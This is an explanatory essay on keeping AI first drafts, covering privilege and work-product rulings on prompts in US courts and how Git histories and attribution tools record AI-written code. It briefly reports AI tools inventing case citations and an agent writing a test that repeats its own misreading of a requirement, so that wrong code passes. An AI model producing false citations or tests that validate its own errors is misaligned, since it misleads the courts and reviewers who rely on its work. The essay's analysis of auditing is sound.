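*Work-product protection* covers material prepared for litigation, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness, even if the lawyer never shows them to the client. The federal civil rule, quoted in Paul Weiss' *AI Tools, Privilege and Work Product*, covers material prepared by or for a party or its representative. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) describes two levels of protection. The other side can obtain "fact" work product if it has a substantial need and can't get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. "Opinion" work product, which includes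 a lawyer's strategy and impressions, is almost impossible to obtain.

An AI draft of a brief fits work-product protection better than attorney-client privilege. An AI system is neither a lawyer nor a client, but a lawyer who prompts it for a brief is plainly preparing for litigation. Courts have mostly considered the question in disputes over prompts.

| Case | Who wrote the prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
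| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Protected, except those used in the complaint |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (May 2025) | The publishers and their agents | Unused prompts protected for the time being |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (December 2025) | Investigators and client witnesses, after the suit began | Not protected |
| *United States v. Heppner* (2026) | A defendant acting on his own | Not protected |
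| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |

In *Tremblay*, the plaintiffs' lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI wanted all the prompts and replies, including those that didn't help the plaintiffs' case. A magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to produce them, reasoning that test results were close to bare facts. District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order in August 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her finding that the prompts contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". McGuireWoods (2024) notes that the plaintiffs had given up protection for the prompts they used in their complaint, but not for the others.

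Van Keulen agreed in the same May 2025 order that struck Chen's paragraph. The publishers had already produced the roughly 4,700 prompts and replies they relied on, and she refused to make them produce the rest at that stage. In December, she granted part of a similar request. The publishers planned to have investigators and client witnesses testify that prompts "anyone could do" still got Claude to produce lyrics. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), she ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt these people had used after the suit began, including those that failed, because Anthropic had to be able to cross-examine them. The lawyers' own prompts stayed protected.

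These prompts tested a chatbot's behaviour and did not ask it to draft anything, but the reasoning seems at least as strong for drafting, where the prompt may state outright what the lawyer intends to argue. The AI's reply is less certain to count as the lawyer's opinion. If a court treated the reply as fact work product, an opponent who showed a substantial need could get it.

### Two rulings from February 2026

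Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected the documents.

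Judge Rakoff found that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, and Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice at his lawyers' direction. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Work-product protection did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he created them.

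Using a business version of the tool that kept Heppner's conversations confidential probably would not have changed the result, though Inside Class Actions suggests it might have. Rakoff wrote that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough by itself to defeat the privilege claim, and his work-product ruling did not depend on confidentiality. It might have mattered more if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Rakoff allowed that Claude might then arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, much as an accountant helping a lawyer can.

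In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month. The plaintiff, who was representing herself in an employment case, had used ChatGPT to help with her filings, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she argued that ChatGPT was only a drafting tool and that the defendants were asking for her thought process. The judge refused the request. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes him as saying that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading text to an AI program destroyed the protection, hardly any modern drafting would be protected.

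For AI drafts, *Warner* is the more useful precedent because it concerned drafting. It also fits the civil rule better, since that rule protects material prepared by a party or a lawyer. Rakoff ruled in a criminal case and openly disagreed with an earlier decision from his own court that had protected a party's own work. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites another New York ruling that reached the opposite conclusion from his in a civil case. A Texas court has also protected ChatGPT consultations in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

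The disagreement matters less to a lawyer who personally drafts a brief with AI, because every version of the doctrine protects the lawyer's own preparation for a case. Clients are in a weaker position. National Law Review described a client using a business AI tool at a lawyer's direction as the most important situation these two rulings left unresolved.

### Expert reports

Since 2010, Rule 26(b)(4)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has protected drafts of an expert witness's report as work product, whatever form they take. Before that, opponents could often obtain drafts and question the expert about changes the lawyers had suggested, so some experts avoided keeping drafts.

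The rule's literal wording also covers a draft that an AI system writes for the expert. But the expert's report must disclose the facts or data the expert considered, and AI may have helped select them. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal district judge's ruling about an expert whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge held that those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

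Suppose an economist gives an AI system 50,000 company emails and asks for those in which managers discuss prices. She reads the 300 it returns, then asks it to draft a report on them. The draft is probably protected, but under this ruling she would have to disclose the first prompt, because it determined which emails she saw. If she had asked only for emails about raising prices, the other side would want to know. If she kept no prompts because she thought of the whole session as drafting, she could lose the evidence for her own method. Running the search and the drafting in separate sessions, and saving both, would make it easier to disclose one without the other. Other judges may not follow the ruling, but saving the prompts takes little effort.

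The rule for expert drafts might not have helped Chen, because it covers reports that experts must provide before testifying at trial, and her declaration was part of a dispute about sampling. A Stanford expert on AI faced a worse consequence than Chen did. A federal judge in Minnesota excluded the expert's whole declaration because it cited fake, AI-generated sources, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*.

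### What lawyers must certify

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who files a paper in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. This duty applies no matter who or what wrote the first draft. Some judges require more. Judge Eumi Lee, who presides over the Concord case, has a standing order that requires certification that lead trial counsel has "personally verified the content's accuracy". Van Keulen found that Anthropic's lawyers had provided neither the certification nor the verification.

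These rules require the lawyer to take responsibility, but neither Rule 11 nor the passage van Keulen quotes requires anyone to keep a first draft. A certification has the same weakness as a police officer's signature. Copeland's name was at the end of both the first and last versions of the Lacey brief. He told Wilner that he had already known the State Bar of California's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check his sources.

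Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* cites a growing number of ethics opinions, including one from the New York City Bar, that warn that using public AI can lead to a loss of privilege. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a court barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the contract prevented the provider from training on the material and allowed the parties to delete it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*). A firm that uses this right to delete may also erase the vendor's copies of its drafts, so it would have to save its own copies first if it wanted a record.

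### The risks of keeping and deleting

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for a brief and gets one with 20 citations, four of them invented. She replaces three and misses the fourth. If she has kept the first draft, she can show that she checked the citations and caught most of the false ones. But the draft also shows she knew the tool was inventing cases, so the judge may ask why she didn't look harder at the rest. Wilner made a similar criticism of the lawyers in Lacey.

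If she has deleted the draft, the judge has only her word. This may be enough, as Wilner accepted the lawyers' sworn accounts without seeing any of the tools' output. It is less likely to be enough if the judge already distrusts her.

Deletion can also break the court's rules. A party that reasonably expects litigation must preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e), if a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable or ending the case, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Privilege allows a party to withhold a relevant document but not to destroy it.

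Routine drafts of briefs seldom matter to the underlying dispute, so deleting them under an ordinary schedule is unlikely to break this rule. An insurer's treatment of a claim, for example, doesn't depend on how its customer's lawyer found a precedent. But once somebody questions a citation, how the lawyers wrote the brief becomes a separate dispute. In Lacey, that happened when Wilner's email arrived at 4 p.m. on 14 April. Deleting the AI tools' output after that would have looked far worse than any of the false citations. Lawyers can't know in advance which brief will be questioned, and a short deletion schedule may erase the first draft before anyone raises a concern.

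After a firm deletes its own copy, the vendor may also still have one. National Law Review reports that a judge in copyright litigation against OpenAI affirmed an order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, even though many had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works. The logs came from users who were not parties to the case. A court may still be able to obtain a conversation that a lawyer has deleted from a public chatbot.

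### Showing the draft only to a judge

A judge can inspect a disputed document privately, or *in camera*, before deciding whether the other side may see it. Lacey's lawyers asked Wilner to do this with State Farm's internal notes, but he refused because of the false citations in their brief. Lawyers could use the same procedure for AI drafts by keeping each first draft in a confidential file and opening it to a judge or special master only if someone questioned the final version.

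Courts already use parts of this arrangement. In Heppner's case, the government agreed to set the AI documents aside unread until Rakoff had ruled on them. Wilner told Lacey's lawyers to keep their sworn statements off the public docket while he investigated. Van Keulen ordered statistics on how many of the publishers' lawyers' prompts had succeeded and failed, which gave Anthropic some information about the publishers' investigation without exposing the prompts.

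When a judge reviews the drafts confidentially, the opponent doesn't see the lawyer's strategy, but the judge does, and may be about to decide the case. Using a special master with no other role in the case would solve that problem but add expense. The opponent also can't challenge drafts it hasn't seen, even though it is the party most likely to notice if a lawyer has submitted only those that make the checking look thorough.

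A lawyer also can't count on the file staying confidential. Wilner attached the sworn statements and a version of the outline to his public order three weeks after he asked for them. A lawyer who relies on a draft to prove diligence may also give up some of its protection, because courts don't let a party use part of a document as evidence and withhold the rest as privileged. In the Concord case, van Keulen applied the rule that such a waiver should be no wider than fairness requires. For a disputed citation, that might mean disclosing the AI's version of the citation and the records of checking it, but not the rest of the draft.

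Firms could make this easier by storing citations separately from arguments. For each citation, the file would contain what the AI system returned, what the lawyer changed, and who opened the source and when. In Concord, the file would have held little more than a link, Claude's citation and the corrected page numbers, so the publishers would have learned little from it about Anthropic's strategy. In Lacey, it would have shown whether an AI tool or Copeland wrote each false quotation, but not whether anybody had read the cases properly, since a lawyer can open a judgment without noticing that it doesn't contain the quotation.

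## Software: what version histories preserve of AI-written code

Programmers kept old drafts long before AI wrote any code. Most software projects use *version control*, most commonly Git, which stores each saved version of the code with its author and date. An auditor often can't find the AI's first draft in a project's Git history, because Git stores only the versions that someone chose to save, and by then a programmer may have corrected the AI's code or thrown it away.

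### How a history loses the first draft

A *commit* is a saved version of the project with a short message about what changed, and Git can produce a diff between any two. On a shared project, programmers usually commit to a *branch*, a separate line of work. They then open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the branch and merge it into the main version. A *squash merge* combines all the branch's commits into one. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves, can write the code, commit it and open the pull request.

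Suppose an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders of $50 or more and a 10 percent discount for members. A programmer asks an agent to write both rules.

| Step | Kept on the branch | Kept in the main history after a squash merge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes `total > 50` for free delivery | No | No |
| The programmer changes this to `total >= 50` and commits it | Yes | Yes |
| The agent redesigns the checkout page, and the programmer undoes it | No | No |
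| The agent writes `total * 0.01` for the discount and commits it | Yes | No |
| The programmer changes this to `total * 0.10` and commits it | Yes | Yes |

The main history now has one commit with two correct lines, although the agent got both rules wrong at first. GitHub, the most popular website for hosting Git projects, usually still lists the original commits on the pull request's page, so an auditor can find the discount error there. The delivery error and the rejected redesign were never recorded in Git.

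Git can also list the commit that last changed each line, using the `git blame` command. But as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, this doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

A team can prevent much of this loss without new software by having the agent commit its code before anyone edits it and by keeping the branch after the merge. The branch will then contain some code that doesn't work, which is useful to an auditor even though it is a nuisance for programmers.

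### Three levels of record

Teams that want to know more about the AI's part can add a label, attribute individual lines or store the whole session.

| | Co-author label | Line attribution | Stored session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured automatically | The AI's name, if the tool adds it | Which lines each agent wrote | Prompts, replies, commands and edits |
| Depends on people | Leaving the label on | Installing the tool and using agents it supports | Opting in and sharing the log |
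| After later edits | Still describes the original commit | The tool updates the line numbers | The log stays the same, but matching it to current code takes work |
| Storage | A few words | Small | Large |
| Risk of leaking secrets | Very low | Low | High |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, labels its commits by default, typically with a line naming Claude as co-author, which makes them fairly easy to find. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, identified 90,321 commits by Claude. But a label covers a whole commit, so it doesn't show whether the AI wrote one line out of 500 or all of them. Whoever writes the message for a squash merge can also remove the label.

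Many developers don't disclose their use of agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, analyses agent pull requests that disclose their origin separately from "silent" ones, which a search for labels would miss.

Labels can also credit AI for code written without it. In March 2026, Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that names its AI assistant, Copilot, as a co-author. The setting was off by default. It's FOSS reports that on 16 April Microsoft switched the default to "all" without a release note or notice to users. The editor then credited Copilot even when people had turned its AI features off, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. Microsoft has since stopped this, but commits from that period may still have false labels, and an auditor who counted them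 would overestimate how much those programmers used AI.

### Line-by-line attribution

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records which lines an agent wrote. According to Git AI, each supported agent runs a command after it edits a file to mark the new lines as the AI's. Lines that a person edits between the agent's turns count as human. When the programmer commits, the tool combines these marks into a *Git note*, a small attachment to the commit. The note lists the line numbers for each agent session and names the agent, the model and the human author. It also links to the session's full log, which Git AI stores outside Git.

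Git notes are attached to particular commits, so a squash merge would normally leave them behind. Git AI moves the attributions to the new commit, and does the same for most other commands that rewrite history. The project lists a few gaps, such as moving a file with `git mv`.

Git AI relies on agents to mark the code they write. It doesn't try to detect AI code from its style, which is sensible because such guesses would often be wrong. If a programmer copies code from a chatbot in a web browser, no agent marks it, so Git AI would presumably count it as human-written.

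A correct attribution can still hide the AI's mistakes. In the shop example, the programmer edited both lines after the agent wrote them. Line attribution records who last wrote a line, so under Git AI's rule both would count as human in the final version, although the agent wrote nearly all of their text. A manager could conclude that the agent had contributed nothing to either line. Without the earlier text, an auditor could not see that the agent had got both wrong.

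*Same mission, bigger stage* (Four Signals, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help show that its coding agent, Codex, is worth its cost. Git AI promotes its tool as a way to measure how much AI code survives review, so OpenAI now has an interest in the result. Customers can check the notes themselves because the tool and its format are open, but they would have more trouble checking a survival rate that OpenAI calculated from other companies' private code.

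Other groups are working on shared formats so that records from different tools can be compared. Cursor published *Agent Trace* (2026) in January as version 0.1.0 and a request for comments. It specifies how to record the model and conversation behind a piece of code, but leaves storage to each tool. In April, Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, rated it "Assess", its category for technologies worth exploring, and reported early interest from teams. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that combines file attribution with a session record that others can replay.

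### Stored sessions

A stored session comes closest to a full draft record. Entire, an open-source tool launched in February 2026, saves the programmer's prompts and the agent's replies, commands and file edits on a separate branch of the project. It links them to the resulting commits. For the shop, the stored session would contain `total > 50`, the rejected redesign and the programmer's reason for rejecting it, if they typed one. con/serve's *Git AI*, a comparison of these tools, suggests using line attribution for compliance reports and stored sessions to preserve the reasoning behind the code.

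Many programmers already publish their sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions that developers logged with Entire or a similar tool, SpecStory, in 1,639 public projects.

Session logs take up much more space than code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of Entire's logs, covers almost 18,000 sessions with 11.6 million logged events, or about 640 per session. If an event takes up two kilobytes, an average session takes up 1.3 megabytes, about as much as 30,000 lines of code. A company can easily afford to store this, but anyone who makes an ordinary full copy of the project also downloads the branch with the logs, which could become annoying after a few thousand sessions.

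Leaked secrets are a more serious problem. If an agent opens a file containing a database password, the log may include it. Before releasing their dataset, Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove passwords and access keys. This cleaned the researchers' copy, but the developers had already put the original logs on public branches. Because Git keeps earlier versions, a developer who deletes a leaked password in a later commit still has to change the password.

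If a programmer abandons everything the agent wrote, Entire doesn't commit the session's log. Leaving out these sessions makes the AI look better than it is, as does leaving out AI scribe drafts that doctors never insert.

### How much AI code people discard

Measuring what programmers reject before they commit code requires data from before the commit, which the research organisation METR collected in a randomized trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks on which developers could use AI. They also gathered data from the code editor and labelled recordings of the developers' screens by hand.

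Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. When they could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code. Finished pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, so an auditor with only the final code would have seen little sign of this work.

Asking the developers would have been a poor substitute. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but AI had actually increased it by 19 percent. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models far behind today's, so the acceptance rate and the slowdown may no longer hold. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that METR's follow-up in February 2026 found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, though METR called this "very weak evidence" because of who chose to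 take part.

*SWE-chat* has newer figures, based on data up to September 2026. For each file, the researchers started with the version before the session and replayed the agent's edits in order, tagging every line the agent added. They then compared the result with what the programmer committed. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4 percent survived into commits. People deleted another 29.8 percent, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest.

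A line counted as deleted might have survived in another form, for example if the programmer moved it to a different file and reworded it. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing similar in the commit for 92. Most of the deletions were therefore real, though some of the deleted code may have worked.

The survival rate across all sessions is probably lower, since the data leaves out the ones programmers abandoned. The data also covers only the 47.7 percent of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits. The first version of the dataset, from April, gave a survival rate of 44.3 percent. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled, so the two rates describe different groups of programmers.

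### What happens after the first commit

Other researchers start from pull requests, which are public and far more numerous than session logs. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 GitHub pull requests labeled "Generated with Claude Code" to 567 others by the same authors in the same projects. Project maintainers merged 83.8 percent of the Claude pull requests and 91.0 percent of the others.

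Of the merged Claude pull requests, 54.9 percent contained only one commit, which Watanabe and colleagues count as acceptance without revision, compared with 58.5 percent of the other merged pull requests. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers read the later commits in the 214 revised Claude pull requests and found bug fixes in 47.7 percent, documentation changes in 29.0 percent and reorganised code in 27.1 percent.

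The 54.9 percent can include first drafts that people edited, because a programmer could have spent an hour fixing Claude's code before making the only commit. The deletions in *SWE-chat* suggest that people often change an agent's code before committing it. Claude may also have written some of the later revisions, since programmers can ask it to make those too. The researchers relied on labels, so some of the pull requests they counted as human may have contained undisclosed AI code.

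Researchers can measure how long each line of code lasts after a merge before someone changes it. Some studies found that agents' code lasts longer than human code, some found that it lasts about as long, and others found that it lasts less time. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated whether differences in method explain the disagreement. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed the data in 88 ways. For example, they varied whether each line or each pull request counted once, and whether renaming a variable counted as a change.

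Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The result for Devin, an agent that works with less supervision, depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a commit that rewrites 500 lines is closer to one decision than to 500. Once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this difference in only 3 of the 22 comparisons, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

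Humans made most of the later changes to agents' code, whichever method the researchers used. When an agent changed the code, it was almost always the same agent that had written it.

This study used only merged code and credited the agent with every line its pull request added, including lines a person had corrected before the merge. It therefore measures how well agents' code lasts after review, not how good the first draft was. Long survival doesn't prove the code is good, since programmers may leave bad code alone if nobody uses it or dares to change it.

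### Finding errors without the draft

Code differs from a police report or a medical note in that anyone can run it again. The written requirement, "free delivery on orders of $50 or more", serves as the source record. A test for the shop could create an order of exactly $50 and check that delivery is free. The agent's `total > 50` would fail and the corrected version would pass. The test would still work in five years, long after a hospital would have deleted a recording of a consultation made on the same day.

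Tests already automate part of code review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that failing builds or tests were among the main reasons agent pull requests were rejected in a hand-labelled sample.

Programs can also scan code for known weaknesses without running it. Baumann and colleagues scanned each commit this way and counted the security warnings it introduced. They found 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines where an agent had written more than 99 percent of the code, 0.15 where the agent and the programmer both contributed, and 0.12 where the human wrote everything. The scan needed only the committed code, but grouping the commits required the attribution data. The difference may partly reflect the projects, because people may give agents different kinds of work. Scanners also raise false alarms.

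*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which scanners detected issues that AI agents had introduced, and 22.7 percent of those issues were still in the latest version of the project.

Tests find only the errors somebody thought to test for. Watanabe and colleagues describe one revision to code that gave a warning when a file operation failed but kept running, possibly with corrupted data. The revision made the program stop instead. If the project's tests never simulated a failed file operation, both versions would pass.

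Agents also write many of the tests. Among the merged pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified, 18.8 percent of Claude's pull requests added or changed tests, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. More tests usually help, but an agent that misreads "$50 or more" as "more than $50" could make the same mistake in the code and in the test. The test would then pass, and it would fail if a programmer corrected the code. An auditor should write at least some tests directly from the requirements.

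A failed test shows that the code is wrong, but not who made the mistake or whether a reviewer had a fair chance of noticing it. Git can often supply part of this information. For example, the history of VS Code shows who proposed changing the co-author setting, who approved it and when. It can't show whether the reviewer thought about people who had turned the AI features off.

### When a person only approves

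In 41.1 percent of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. The share of such sessions rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in the most recent months. In such sessions, a diff between the first draft and the final version mostly compares the agent's earlier work with its later work.

Suppose the shop's programmer had typed "an order of exactly $50 should qualify too", and the agent had changed `>` to `>=`. The versions before and after the change would be the same if the agent had found the error itself by running a test. Only the prompt shows that a person caught it. An auditor of this kind of work therefore needs the conversation as well as the drafts.

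Programmers objected to the agent's work or corrected it after about 46 percent of prompts, whether the agent wrote all of the code or only some of it. An AI model counted these responses, so the figure is approximate. It suggests that people who leave the writing to an agent still pay attention to what it does, though a programmer can complain about a broken button without reading any code.

Some review takes place before any code exists. Claude Code can present a plan and wait for approval. Presenting a plan made up 0.1 percent of agents' actions in *SWE-chat*, but it was the last action before 14.7 percent of users' interruptions. A programmer who rejects a bad plan may prevent more errors than one who corrects the resulting code. Neither the first draft of the code nor the final version would show that rejection, so an auditor should ask for the plans too.

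If the AI coding session isn't saved, the approval is often the only record of human review left. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. As with unedited medical notes, the lack of a record doesn't show whether anyone checked the work.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, compared 41 Copilot fixes that maintainers had merged without comment with 70 they had rejected without comment. The merged and rejected fixes had similar descriptions and were about the same size. But the merged fixes came from projects that had accepted 77 percent of agents' pull requests on average, compared with 45 percent for the rejected ones. The approval record doesn't show whether a maintainer approved a fix out of habit or had learned that Copilot does good work on the project, which would make a quick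 approval reasonable.

A long review time doesn't show that someone reviewed the code carefully. According to *Vibe Coding*, review times rose steeply in data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026, but so did bugs per developer and incidents per pull request. A pull request that stays open for three days may have spent nearly all of that time waiting for a reviewer.

A team could measure the quality of approval more directly by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did with replies to patients. It could occasionally submit an agent's pull request with a known, plausible bug and record whether the reviewer catches it. To avoid harming anyone, the team could do this on a copy of the project that never reaches customers, but the reviewers would have to believe the copy was real, and they might resent the trick. The team could instead use bugs it found after the code was approved, and check who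 had approved it and what they had asked the agent to change.
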